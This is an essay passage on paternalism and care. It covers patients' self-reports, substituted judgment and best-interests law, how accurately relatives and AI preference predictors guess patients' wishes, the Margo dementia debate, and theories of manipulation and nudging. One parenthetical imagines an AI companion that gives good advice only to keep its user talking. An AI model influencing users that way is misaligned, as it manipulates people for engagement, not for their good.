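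What people say about themselves is often the best evidence a helper has. Even to assess the lump in Ana's neck, a nurse needs Ana's account. The nurse can feel that the lump is hard, but only Ana can tell her that it has been there for two months. A helper who ignored Ana's account to focus on her actual situation would know less about that situation.

What people say about themselves is more reliable on some subjects than on others. Eyal and colleagues note that people's reports of their own beliefs, feelings and attitudes predict their behavior better than other measures do, but that people are often wrong when they try to explain their own minds. A man may blame his exhaustion on the mattress, while his wife hears him stop breathing several times an hour as he sleeps. His report is good evidence that he's exhausted but poor evidence of the cause, so she should believe that he's tired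 and send him to a doctor before he buys a new bed.

It is harder to rely on what people say about themselves when someone may be coercing them. A woman with a broken wrist tells a nurse that she fell downstairs, while her husband stands beside her and answers half the questions. If the nurse writes down "fall" on the principle that patients know best, she isn't respecting the woman, because the husband may have chosen the words. Eyal and colleagues recommend putting people "in a situation where they can answer honestly" before asking, so the nurse can ask the husband to wait outside and then ask the woman again. If the woman still says that she fell, the nurse has to leave the question open and make sure the woman knows where to go if she ever wants to say something else.

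People sometimes hide problems from a helper because they are afraid of what the helper will do. An old man tells a social worker that he is managing very well, because he thinks she'll put him in a home if he mentions that he fell twice last week. If he knew that she couldn't move him without his agreement, he could safely tell her about the falls, and she could get him a rail for the bath. Giving people the final say can therefore make them more honest about their situation, as well as protect them from bad decisions.

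These cases also give helpers a convenient excuse to disbelieve what people say about themselves. A doctor who thinks that nobody could be happy with quadriplegia can assume that every cheerful patient is in denial, and then no patient can correct him. Nelsen is right that the person receiving care can be mistaken too, but the carer needs a reason to doubt her besides her disagreement. The husband's presence in the room is one such reason, and a patient's refusal to put weight on a leg she says doesn't hurt is another.

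### The right to decide

All of this treats what people say about themselves as evidence, which stronger evidence can outweigh. But people who object to paternalism often mean that a person has the right to decide about her own life even when she is wrong.

Knowing the most about your own situation is different from having the right to decide what to do about it, and a person can have either without the other. A five-year-old is the best witness to where her stomach hurts, but her parents decide whether she has the operation. Ana may be wrong that her hard, fixed lump is nothing, and her friend may know it. Her friend can argue with her, show her the guidelines and offer to drive her to the clinic, but she still can't drug Ana and take her there.

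Mill makes both claims. His argument about knowledge works only while the person knows better than the helper, which a good scan can change. But he also says that a person's own way of living is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is best in itself. His example of a bridge combines the two claims. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill lets us pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks we should warn him and let him choose. In the first case, we are correcting the man's mistake about the bridge. In the second, he may know exactly how risky it is and want to cross anyway, and knowing more about the bridge wouldn't give anyone else the right to stop him.

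Kant and Morris rely mainly on the second claim. Suppose an assistant knows his employer so well that every morning he lays out the clothes the employer would have picked. The employer has no mistake to complain about, but he may still want to be asked, because they are his clothes. Or he may be glad to have one less thing to think about, in which case he can tell the assistant to carry on.

Some people will use their right to decide in ways that harm them, and having that right doesn't make what they say true. Both points apply to Gopnik and colleagues' example of the father in an unsafe house. He knows better than his daughter what the house means to him, but she may well be the better judge of how likely he is to fall on the stairs. She should tell him plainly about the risk, because he needs to know it to decide. If he understands it and still wants to stay, she can keep arguing and offer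 to pay for a stairlift, but she can't sell the house while he is in hospital.

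## Deciding for people who cannot say what they want

A helper who isn't sure what someone wants should usually ask, but some people can't answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home. Medics revived her, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. Her doctors asked her family whether to continue it. S had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted. Continuing to feed her is also a decision, so someone has to decide for her.

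### Three ways to decide

If S had foreseen this, she could have left an advance directive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* defines as instructions for medical decisions after a person loses the capacity to make them. Most people never write one, and those who do may not foresee what happens to them. For example, S might have refused a ventilator without thinking about a feeding tube.

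Without a directive, S's family could use substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that the answer should determine the decision. S's parents could be sure that she would refuse the tube and still reject the moral claim.

Under the best-interests standard, they must instead choose whatever would be best for S overall. Her wishes normally count, along with her comfort and her chances of recovery. This standard also covers people who have never been able to make such decisions, such as Kittay's daughter Sesha, for whom it is hard to say what "she would have decided" means.

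### English law and the UN committee

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, anyone who decides for an adult who lacks capacity must act in that person's best interests. The Act doesn't define "best interests", but it requires the decision-maker to consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and to help them take part in the decision as far as they can. The decision-maker must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, their beliefs and values, and anything they wrote while they had capacity. Where practicable and appropriate, the decision-maker must consult the person's carers and others interested in their welfare.

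The government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe the best-interests test as objective and distinguish it from substituted judgment. None of the factors listed in the Act has priority, although a well-considered written statement by the person is likely to carry particular weight. English judges have since given more weight to the patient's point of view. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from that point of view.

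Doctors must follow an advance refusal of treatment if it is valid and covers the situation, even if they think treatment would be better for the patient. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which oversees the disability rights convention, wants to abolish the best-interests standard for adults. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, it tells governments to use "the best interpretation of will and preferences" instead when serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants. As Donnelly points out in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, the committee also rejects the functional test of capacity, under which a person can lose the right to make a decision if she can't understand or weigh the relevant information. The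 committee thinks this test discriminates against disabled people and is based on the presumption that others can measure the inner workings of their minds.

Suppose a man with a brain injury wants to go back to his flat, where he has twice left the gas on. Under the Act, a social worker may weigh his wish against the danger and choose a care home. Under the committee's standard, she would have to start from his wish to go home and look for ways to support it, such as replacing the gas cooker. The committee explicitly protects a person's right to take risks and make mistakes. (His neighbours' safety is a different matter, since they haven't chosen the risk.)

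In 2018 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities broadened its definition of substitute decision-making by correcting an "and" to "or". The definition lists three features: somebody removes a person's legal capacity, somebody other than that person can appoint the decision-maker, and the decisions follow the person's supposed best interests. Any one of these is now enough. If a court has removed a woman's legal capacity, her guardianship therefore still belongs to the kind of system the committee wants to abolish, even if her guardian scrupulously follows her wishes. According to the International Disability Alliance, the committee was still pressing Finland on this in 2025.

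S's doctors would ask her family similar questions under either standard, about what she believed, how she lived and whether she had ever talked about such cases. The standards differ when that evidence runs out, because the Act lets the doctors ask what would be good for her, while the committee still wants an interpretation of her will. Skowron warns against treating the "best" interpretation as simply the true one. For example, S may once have said that she'd hate to be a burden. This may fit both stopping the feeding and continuing it in a nursing home, so whoever chooses between those readings needs a reason besides accuracy.

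### How well relatives predict

Nobody can check a guess about what S wants by asking her, so researchers give hypothetical scenarios to patients who can still answer and see whether relatives or other surrogates predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a 2006 review in which David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain life. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that they did better when the scenario involved the patient's current health (79%) than when it involved dementia (58%), which is when families are more likely to need the answer.

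Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies relevant to dementia, gives a median of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over who had partners. They found that 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and 41.8% were wrong about how much their partner cared about choosing where to die. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. These people were somewhat more accurate than the others but still made many mistakes.

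These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much patients' preferences differ. If nearly everybody wants a treatment, a relative can score well by saying yes without knowing anything about the patient. In a study of stroke decisions, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug in 96% of cases. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so someone who always said yes would have done slightly better. The table shows the same comparison for other questions.

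| Question | Relatives or other surrogates who were right | Score for always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the patient want a clot-dissolving drug? (stroke study) | 96% | 97.5% |
| Would the patient want a procedure to remove the clot instead? (stroke study) | 87% | 90.5% |
| Would your partner forgo life-prolonging treatment if recovery of capacity was unlikely? (Meier and colleagues) | 81% | 95% |
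| Would your partner want resuscitation? (Meier and colleagues) | at most 73% | 63% |

Swiss partners could also answer that they had no idea, which lowers their score. Even so, relatives beat the simple rule only on resuscitation, the question on which people differed most. The stroke researchers also calculated kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from -0.02 to 0.18, so knowing the patient had helped very little.

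Relatives also tend to project their own preferences onto the patient. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement from one-off informal conversations beforehand, although some smaller studies found that discussion helped. Eyal's couples predicted each other better only on the statements they had discussed. Similarly, a wife who has heard her husband say "no machines" may not know what he thinks about antibiotics.

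### Predicting by computer

A computer might predict patients' wishes better than relatives do. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would ask many people which treatments they'd want in various situations and record their age, sex, education, religion, health and general values. A statistical model would then compare an unconscious patient with those people and estimate how likely she was to want a treatment. For example, it might predict that most young women with S's background would refuse the feeding tube.

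Earp and colleagues want to predict S's wishes from information about S herself rather than from her background. Their personalised predictor would be a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, trained further on text by or about one person, such as emails, blog posts and medical records. Better still, the person could answer questions about treatment while she is well, or make a series of choices between, say, a longer life and more independence. If she had done none of this, her family could answer questions about her.

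The output would include the treatment she would probably want, how she would want the decision made (for instance, with her husband involved), and how sure she would be. The model could also cite evidence. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model cites a 1990 email where a man wrote that he would never want to live on unable to communicate, as a friend's father had after a stroke.

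They would test it much as researchers test relatives, by asking people with capacity hypothetical questions and comparing their answers with predictions from the model, their relatives and a simpler predictor. Where possible, they would also study people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover. These tests cannot confirm what a particular unconscious patient would have chosen, and a patient who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. People also change their minds without such an illness. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

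*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, presented the first working predictor built with machine learning. The predictor used survey answers from 1,811 Swiss people to predict who would want resuscitation. One version used only demographic data, another used what a hospital record would probably contain, and a third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than people's partners, and the best reached 70.6%. But the data came from the same survey that Meier and colleagues used, and 63.3% of their respondents wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar here, the best version was only about seven percentage points more accurate than assuming that everyone wants resuscitation.

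Language models have produced similar numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng), GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy when given a sample of each patient's other choices.

In another of Cheng's experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, a similar project by Reed and Ozdemir, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they had derived from real people's choices about cancer care. Synthetic patients may well be more consistent than real ones.

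The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project reports the highest figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no sample size. In a related study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), people worked through five scenarios about resuscitation with a GPT-4o agent, which received their earlier answers in each new prompt. If people see such a system's suggestion before they decide, some of the agreement may come from persuasion.

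Earp and colleagues also take encouragement from a study in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's answers on a social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have gotten 68% right, the same accuracy relatives had in 2006 on different questions.

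### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose the demographic predictor predicts that S would refuse the tube and happens to be right. If S had privately come to believe that any life is worth living, her age and education would have been the same, and so would the prediction. The predictor doesn't track what S values, just as the nurse who tells every friend that a neck lump is nothing doesn't track the friend's condition. The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin make the related objection that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than an accurate guess.

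Earp and colleagues reply that we don't ask this much of relatives. A grandson may know that his grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, but not know why. Most of us would still let him speak for his grandfather. That seems right, but the grandson is repeating what his grandfather told him, and would have said something else if his grandfather had. So the example shows that a surrogate needn't understand the patient's reasons, but not that matching the patient to similar people is enough.

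A personalised predictor is supposed to meet this objection, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that it can't. If S's emails show what she wanted, her family should read the emails themselves, with their dates and context, because a model trained on them can't tell a considered view from a joke. If the emails don't show what she wanted, the model will fall back on general patterns. It might infer from her Chinese food orders and the horror films she watched that she would refuse life support. The answer would sound like S, which makes it more misleading than an openly statistical one. Marchegiani would rather use AI to search a patient's writings for relevant passages and show them word for word to her family and doctors.

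This is a good proposal when such passages exist, but the dilemma leaves out evidence that no single passage contains. For example, S might have turned down promotions, treatments and holidays for years because each would have made her depend on other people. A husband could reasonably infer something from that pattern, and a model might too. But the family would find it hard to tell whether the model's answer was based on the pattern or was just a plausible guess.

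### Whose decision is it?

Even a perfect prediction isn't a decision by S, just as the assistant's perfect choice of clothes wasn't a decision by his employer. A guess by her husband isn't her decision either. Earp and colleagues suggest asking people in advance whether they want a predictor, what it may read and how much weight it should have. They also welcome a proposal from Ballantyne and Style to have the model draft an advance directive, which the person corrects while she still can. If she then signs it, the decision is hers, but S never had the chance to do this.

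A predictor must also predict the right thing. A man might badly want to live but be so terrified of needles that he would have refused a life-saving injection. Earp and colleagues agree with their critic Schwan that the predictor should follow the man's deeper values and recommend the injection. Its recommendation would then be closer to Harsanyi's informed preferences than to a forecast of behaviour. But this makes the tests harder to interpret, because they score a model on whether it matches what people say they would choose. If the man said he would refuse, the tests would count the correct recommendation as an error.

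Some people care more about who decides for them than about how accurately that person predicts their wishes. A woman might want her husband to choose for her even if he often guesses wrong, because she trusts him and he will have to live with the result. The US President's Council on Bioethics criticised living wills for putting self-determination first when a person needs "loyal and loving care", and preferred that people name someone they trust. Yet Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Many people would also like to spare their families the burden of deciding.

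The relatives see it a little differently. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use one because they went by the patient's best interests. (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue that predictions can help there too, since what a patient wants affects what is good for her.)

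For S, whose husband and parents disagree, a prediction could be very useful or very harmful. Critics worry that a daughter or husband would find it hard to challenge a number, even a poorly supported one. Earp and colleagues would make the tool optional and leave people responsible for the decision. Biller-Andorno and colleagues, who are among the critics, think a predictor should clearly outperform relatives before anyone uses it to settle family disputes. A score of about 70% doesn't meet that standard.

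### Margo

In the best-known case about dementia, we already know what the person would have wanted. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, used to visit Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed mystery novels, although her place in them jumped around from day to day, and she painted the same picture repeatedly. Bae (2018) reports in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* that Firlik called her "one of the happiest people I have known". In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

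Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo might have wanted a life of independence and clear thought, and believed that years of dementia would spoil it. Dworkin takes autonomy to be the ability to shape a life according to one's own convictions. Since Margo can no longer do that, he thinks her earlier decision stands. He thinks following it also serves her best interests, because her critical interests survive even if she has forgotten them, much as the deceived businessman's life went badly without his noticing. Dworkin allows that we might have other reasons to treat her, but he insists that doing so would violate her autonomy.

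The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that many people take life as it comes instead of planning it as a story with a fitting end, and that they may sign a directive with little idea of what dementia is like. People who keep their capacity can change their directives as they learn more, but Margo can't. Dresser also raises the possibility that dementia changes someone so much that the woman who signed has little claim to govern the woman who now enjoys painting. She would give much more weight to how Margo is doing now and treat the pneumonia.

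Her point about information is the more persuasive, and the disabled people who rated their lives far higher than doctors expected are evidence for it. But it doesn't cover every directive. Margo might have nursed her own mother through ten years of contented dementia and still have refused the same for herself. The argument about identity would cover that case, but if Margo is now a different person, it's hard to see why the earlier Margo's savings should pay for her care or why the earlier Margo's daughter should visit.

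In "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that both of them overlook the ability of many people with Alzheimer's to value things, even after they lose their grasp of their life as a whole. Valuing something goes beyond wanting it, because the person thinks it is worth caring about and would think it a mistake to stop. Jaworska describes a patient called Dr B, who dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler" but took pride in helping with a researcher's project. He needed other people to work out how he could take part, but he still had convictions for them to follow. On her view, such convictions count as critical interests and can outweigh a directive. If Margo only enjoys her days and no longer values anything in this sense, the argument gives no reason to reject Dworkin's answer.

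A carer who wants to respond to Margo's actual situation therefore has to decide whether that means her present experience, in which she is happy and has a treatable infection, or the whole life she shaped, including what she thought would ruin it. Dworkin and Dresser disagree about which should determine her care, though they could agree on all the facts about both.

More accurate prediction won't resolve this disagreement. A model trained on Margo's old letters would predict that she refuses treatment, and one trained on her behaviour in the day room might predict that she wants to go on living. Both could be correct, since one predicts what she wanted then and the other what she wants now. Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences a patient held when she was last autonomous, which already favours Dworkin's side.

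English law also leans toward following the directive if it meets the formal requirements. But a refusal is no longer valid if Margo has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, and lawyers could argue about whether enjoying her life counts. The UN committee lets people state in a directive when it should take effect and cease, but its standard gives no way to choose between Margo's earlier will and what she seems to want now.

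How much Dworkin and Dresser disagree also depends on the treatment. If Margo needed weeks on a ventilator, with strangers holding her hands away from a tube whose purpose she couldn't understand, Dresser would also have a reason to refuse it for her. They disagree most sharply about a week of antibiotic tablets, which Margo might happily take.

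## When helping becomes manipulation

Margo may no longer have been able to weigh arguments about her treatment, but most people who need help still can. A helper who disagrees with them can explain her reasons or look for another way to get them to do what she wants. Plato discussed the difference in the *Gorgias* (c. 380 BCE) and was especially critical of people who aim only to please.

### The doctor and the pastry cook

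In the dialogue, Socrates compares medicine with pastry-making. A doctor aims at what is good for the body and can explain why a treatment works, while a pastry cook aims at what tastes pleasant. The cook knows from experience what people like but can't explain what his food does to them, so Socrates calls pastry-making a knack and a kind of flattery. The cook also pretends to know which foods are best for the body. If he and a doctor had to compete before children, or adults with no more sense than children, Socrates thinks the doctor would starve to death.

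The cook decides what to make by predicting how people will respond, so he would bake the same cake for a diabetic as for anyone else who liked cake. It would be fine to sell it as cake, but he passes it off as health food.

Gorgias, the speaker the dialogue is named after, describes a harder case. His brother is a doctor, and Gorgias boasts that he has often persuaded patients to take medicine or have surgery after they refused his brother. Like his brother, he wants the patients to be healthy. But he also boasts that a good speaker could beat a doctor in a contest for a public medical post, so his skill works just as well for someone who knows no medicine. A patient who agrees to surgery because Gorgias speaks well might have agreed to a useless operation too.

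The cook chooses his aim without regard to the person's situation. Gorgias has a sound aim, but his method has little to do with why the treatment would help. Modern philosophers might call either of them manipulative, though they disagree about what manipulation is.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday tactics that include exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgment. No simple definition fits them all. Manipulation often involves deception, but it doesn't have to. In Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, an employee who wants a promotion deceives nobody when he openly drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping she will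 relapse. Manipulation also doesn't have to do harm, since a cafeteria manager may use it to get people to eat better.

Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A reason here is something that really counts in favour of an action. For example, a hard lump in Ana's neck is a reason for her to see a doctor.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons there may be for it. For example, a car salesman might ask a customer to imagine what her colleagues will think when they see her in the car. Even if he believes the car suits her, on Klenk's account he is manipulating her if he would have used that line whether or not it helped her see why it suits her.

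Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, argues in a 2025 book that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the circumstances, or a choice that goes against the person's own judgment, as when a father gives in to nagging and buys a phone he still thinks his son shouldn't have.

In *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, Renzo (2021) argues that a manipulator interferes with a person's capacity to respond to reasons, so the person either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reasons. The manipulator must also work through the person's own thinking. Hitting someone on the head would stop her from responding to reasons, but it wouldn't be manipulation. Tom Sawyer manipulates his friends into painting a fence by pretending to enjoy it, so they decide for themselves to join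 in.

If Ana's friend uses the made-up story about a dead cousin to get her to the clinic, all four philosophers could call this manipulation. The death of an imaginary cousin is not a reason to see a doctor, and the friend didn't choose the story to help Ana understand her lump. The story also leaves Ana with a false belief and has her doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

The theories differ when the friend is willing to say anything that might work but happens to try the truth first. She says that hard, fixed lumps are sometimes cancer, and Ana goes. Klenk would still call this manipulation if the friend didn't care whether her words showed Ana why she should go. To call it manipulation, Noggle would have to find a mistake on Ana's part, and the only likely one is about why the friend was speaking.

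### Carlos praises his boss

In Gorin's best example of a manipulative truth, Carlos tells his boss, Lucinda, at the company holiday party that her restructuring of the distribution system was brilliant. He means it, but he would have said it even if he had thought her work incompetent, because his last performance review went badly and he wants her to like him. He knows she has heard the same praise from many others, and that his opinion of her work probably carries little weight with her.

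Everything Carlos says about the restructuring is true, as far as he knows. He misleads Lucinda only about what he is doing. She thinks he is responding to her work, when he is just trying to get her to like him. His plan depends on this mistake, because she would be unlikely to warm to him if she knew.

We can test Carlos as we tested Ana's helpers, by changing one thing at a time. He would have praised the restructuring in the same words if it had been a disaster, and he would have kept quiet if Lucinda had been known to despise compliments. So his praise depends on how he expects Lucinda to react, while his private opinion depends on her work. In a way he is worse than the nurse who tells every friend, without looking, that a lump is nothing, because Carlos has looked and has an honest opinion he could give.

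Gorin quotes the philosopher Sarah Buss, who observes that manipulation can keep someone "from governing herself with an accurate understanding of her situation". Part of Lucinda's situation is that an employee wants something from her. She may go easier on Carlos at his next review and believe she is doing so because he has good judgment.

Buss nevertheless denies that manipulation usually takes away a person's autonomy, since the person still makes her own choice. A case from Renzo helps show why. Bianca decides to kill an innocent man because she has overwhelming evidence that he is about to set off a bomb. In one version, someone who dislikes the man has misled her on purpose. In another, she has seen an optical illusion. She reasons equally well in both, so the manipulator has given her a false picture of her situation without damaging her ability to choose.

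Decent people also praise others to please them, which makes Carlos harder to condemn. A woman may tell her brother that he sang well partly because he needs cheering up. What matters is whether she would have said it if he had sung badly. If she would have talked about the costumes instead, he can still learn something about his singing from her praise. Some compliments aren't meant as evidence at all. Hosts know that guests thank them for a lovely evening even after a dull party.

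Even sound advice can be part of a manipulative plan. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Gorin imagines someone who means to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. To earn your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice and good arguments. You are better off for the advice, and might be even if he left the country before telling the lie, but you'd be right to feel manipulated if you read his diary. (An AI companion that gave good advice only to keep its user talking would raise a similar worry.)

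According to Breakey (2023), a speaker can manipulate someone even without such a plot. In his example, one person gives another accurate, relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes, but deliberately leaves out facts she thinks would mislead him. Ana's friend might do this by not mentioning that most neck lumps are harmless, in case Ana uses that as an excuse to stay at home. This is a milder fault than inventing a cousin. But the friend could easily mention that most lumps are harmless and explain why this is less reassuring about a lump that is hard and has been there for two months. Ana would then know how to interpret the same fact when she read it online that night.

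### A bad aim and a hidden reason

Gorin classifies manipulators by their motives as well as their actions. Suppose a man wants his elderly mother to sell her house and move to a flat.

| Does he think the move would be good for her? | Why he wants it | How he persuades her | What Gorin would call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | he needs money from the sale | he exaggerates the number of burglaries nearby | unreasonable manipulation |
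| yes | he needs money from the sale | he points out that the flat is near her friends, because that works best | reasonable but non-paternalistic manipulation |
| yes | it would be good for her | he exaggerates the number of burglaries nearby | paternalistic manipulation |
| yes | it would be good for her | he points out that the flat is near her friends, so that she can judge for herself | rational persuasion |

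When the son wants the money but uses a good argument, his mother may still benefit from the move. But this is partly luck, since he would have found another argument if her friends had lived on the other side of town. A son who persuades her honestly would drop an argument that turned out to be unsound, even if she hadn't noticed the flaw, because he wants her to be convinced for the right reasons.

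The well-meaning son who exaggerates the burglaries is the most interesting case for a theory of care. If he found out that the flat was damp, he would stop trying to move his mother there. His aim therefore depends on her actual situation, and he has the concern for her that the swindler lacked for the widow. He cares for her by those two standards, even though he is manipulating her.

His method can also defeat his purpose. If he had told her he thought she was lonely, she could have replied that the woman next door comes in for coffee every morning, which he might not have known. Because he talks about burglars instead, she buys a better lock. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) objects to manipulation partly for the reason Mill gave against interference, that outsiders usually know less about a person's life than that person does. Sunstein also gives the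 Kantian objection that manipulation insults a person's dignity, which would apply even if the son knew everything about her.

### Stopping someone from going back

Manipulating a friend is easiest to defend when it protects a decision she has already made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but now feels tempted to return. Irving manipulates her into staying away, which seems to support her autonomy rather than undermine it. A friend who manipulated Halwani's unhappy wife would have a weaker case, because the wife still wanted to save her marriage.

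The entry doesn't say what Irving does, and the details matter because an appeal to emotion isn't manipulative in itself. He might read out a message Tonya sent him on the night she left, describing what her partner had done. This could frighten her, but if the man is dangerous, her fear is warranted and helps her see the danger.

Suppose instead that Irving tells Tonya, falsely, that her partner already has a new girlfriend, and she stays away because she is jealous and hurt. This is a clear case of what Renzo describes, since she does what she has reason to do for the wrong reason. If she learns next month that there was never a girlfriend, she no longer has that reason to stay away, and she has a new reason to distrust the friend who warned her about him. Her partner may also have spent years teaching her to doubt her own judgment, and Irving's lie gives her another false belief to sort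 out.

Noggle's entry suggests that Irving's manipulation is probably not wrong on balance, though it would have been better to find another way. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could say that Irving reduces Tonya's autonomy tonight to protect it for years. Renzo replies, in a later paper the entry discusses, that a manipulator who helps someone reach her own goal still imposes an end on her. The manipulator takes it upon himself to make sure she achieves the goal, and doesn't leave her free to decide whether or how to pursue it.

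Renzo is right that Tonya may change her mind, and that wanting to go back isn't proof that she has stopped thinking. But his reply would be weaker if she had told Irving beforehand, "If I try to go back, say whatever you have to," because she would have chosen both the goal and the means. It would also be weaker if her partner had threatened to kill her, she had her coat on, and Irving had already tried everything true he could think of. He could then lie to get her through the night and admit it in the morning, but the emergency wouldn't excuse him if he were still inventing girlfriends in the spring.

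Gorin would allow manipulation in some cases without regret. He imagines a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make the decision that her own considered judgments support. Her doctor gets her to make it by choosing how to present the information. Gorin thinks there is nothing wrong with this, because the patient isn't sufficiently responsive to reasons and she has good reason, from her own point of view, to make the decision. But in the working draft, Gorin adds a case where a man wants a loan from a severely depressed friend who has good reason to lend him the money. He could manipulate her today or explain his reasons tomorrow, when she will be able to consider them. Gorin thinks he should probably wait.

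### Nudges

The doctor's method in the depression case is a nudge. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use this word for a subtle influence that steers people toward better choices without forcing them. For example, a cafeteria manager might put fruit at eye level, or a surgeon might say that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that more patients agree to surgery when they hear the survival rate.

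Defenders of nudges point out that something has to go at eye level and the surgeon has to mention one of the figures first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example in which a man and his rival for a job are riding a packed underground train to their interviews. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle the man to bump his rival out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, the surgeon can't avoid framing the figures somehow, but she is still responsible if she chooses a frame to get the patient to decide a certain way.

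Gorin's example of Dr Rasmussin is an extreme case of this. His patient, Ms Jackson, is 90 and probably has no more than six months to live. She wants an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't life-threatening. Rasmussin has already decided not to give it to her, because he thinks it would be futile and other patients need the resources more. Rather than upset her by saying so, he tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, and she "refuses" it.

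Ms Jackson goes home thinking well of her doctor and believing she has made a choice, when there was none to make. Rasmussin may be right about the treatment, but if he had told her the truth, she could have asked for a second opinion or complained. He used the same psychological effect as the doctor with the depressed patient, so we can't judge from the technique alone whether a nudge is good care.

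Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. A simple version is to imagine what would happen if the helper explained the nudge. If the cafeteria put up a sign saying that the fruit is at eye level because people then eat more of it, many customers wouldn't mind and would still take an apple, and anyone who wanted cake could see where it was. But if Rasmussin explained why he had chosen the 10% figure, Ms Jackson would be furious. The surgeon could pass this test by giving both figures. Their order might still influence the patient a little, but he would have what he needs to decide.

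Klenk's definition is broad enough to count many nudges as manipulation, because the people who design them often care more about what works than about giving anyone insight. It also covers parents who get a toddler into a coat by making a game of it. But Klenk treats manipulation as a morally neutral term, and suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible.

### Is manipulation usually harmless?

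Shlomo Cohen goes further in a 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so. He thinks it has a bad name because people think of the most extreme examples. He doesn't believe any strict definition can capture it, but suggests we see an influence as manipulation when it resembles operating a machine. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get past psychological barriers when reasoning with them would fail or make things worse. He argues in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) that it can even promote respect, through politeness and by protecting people's privacy.

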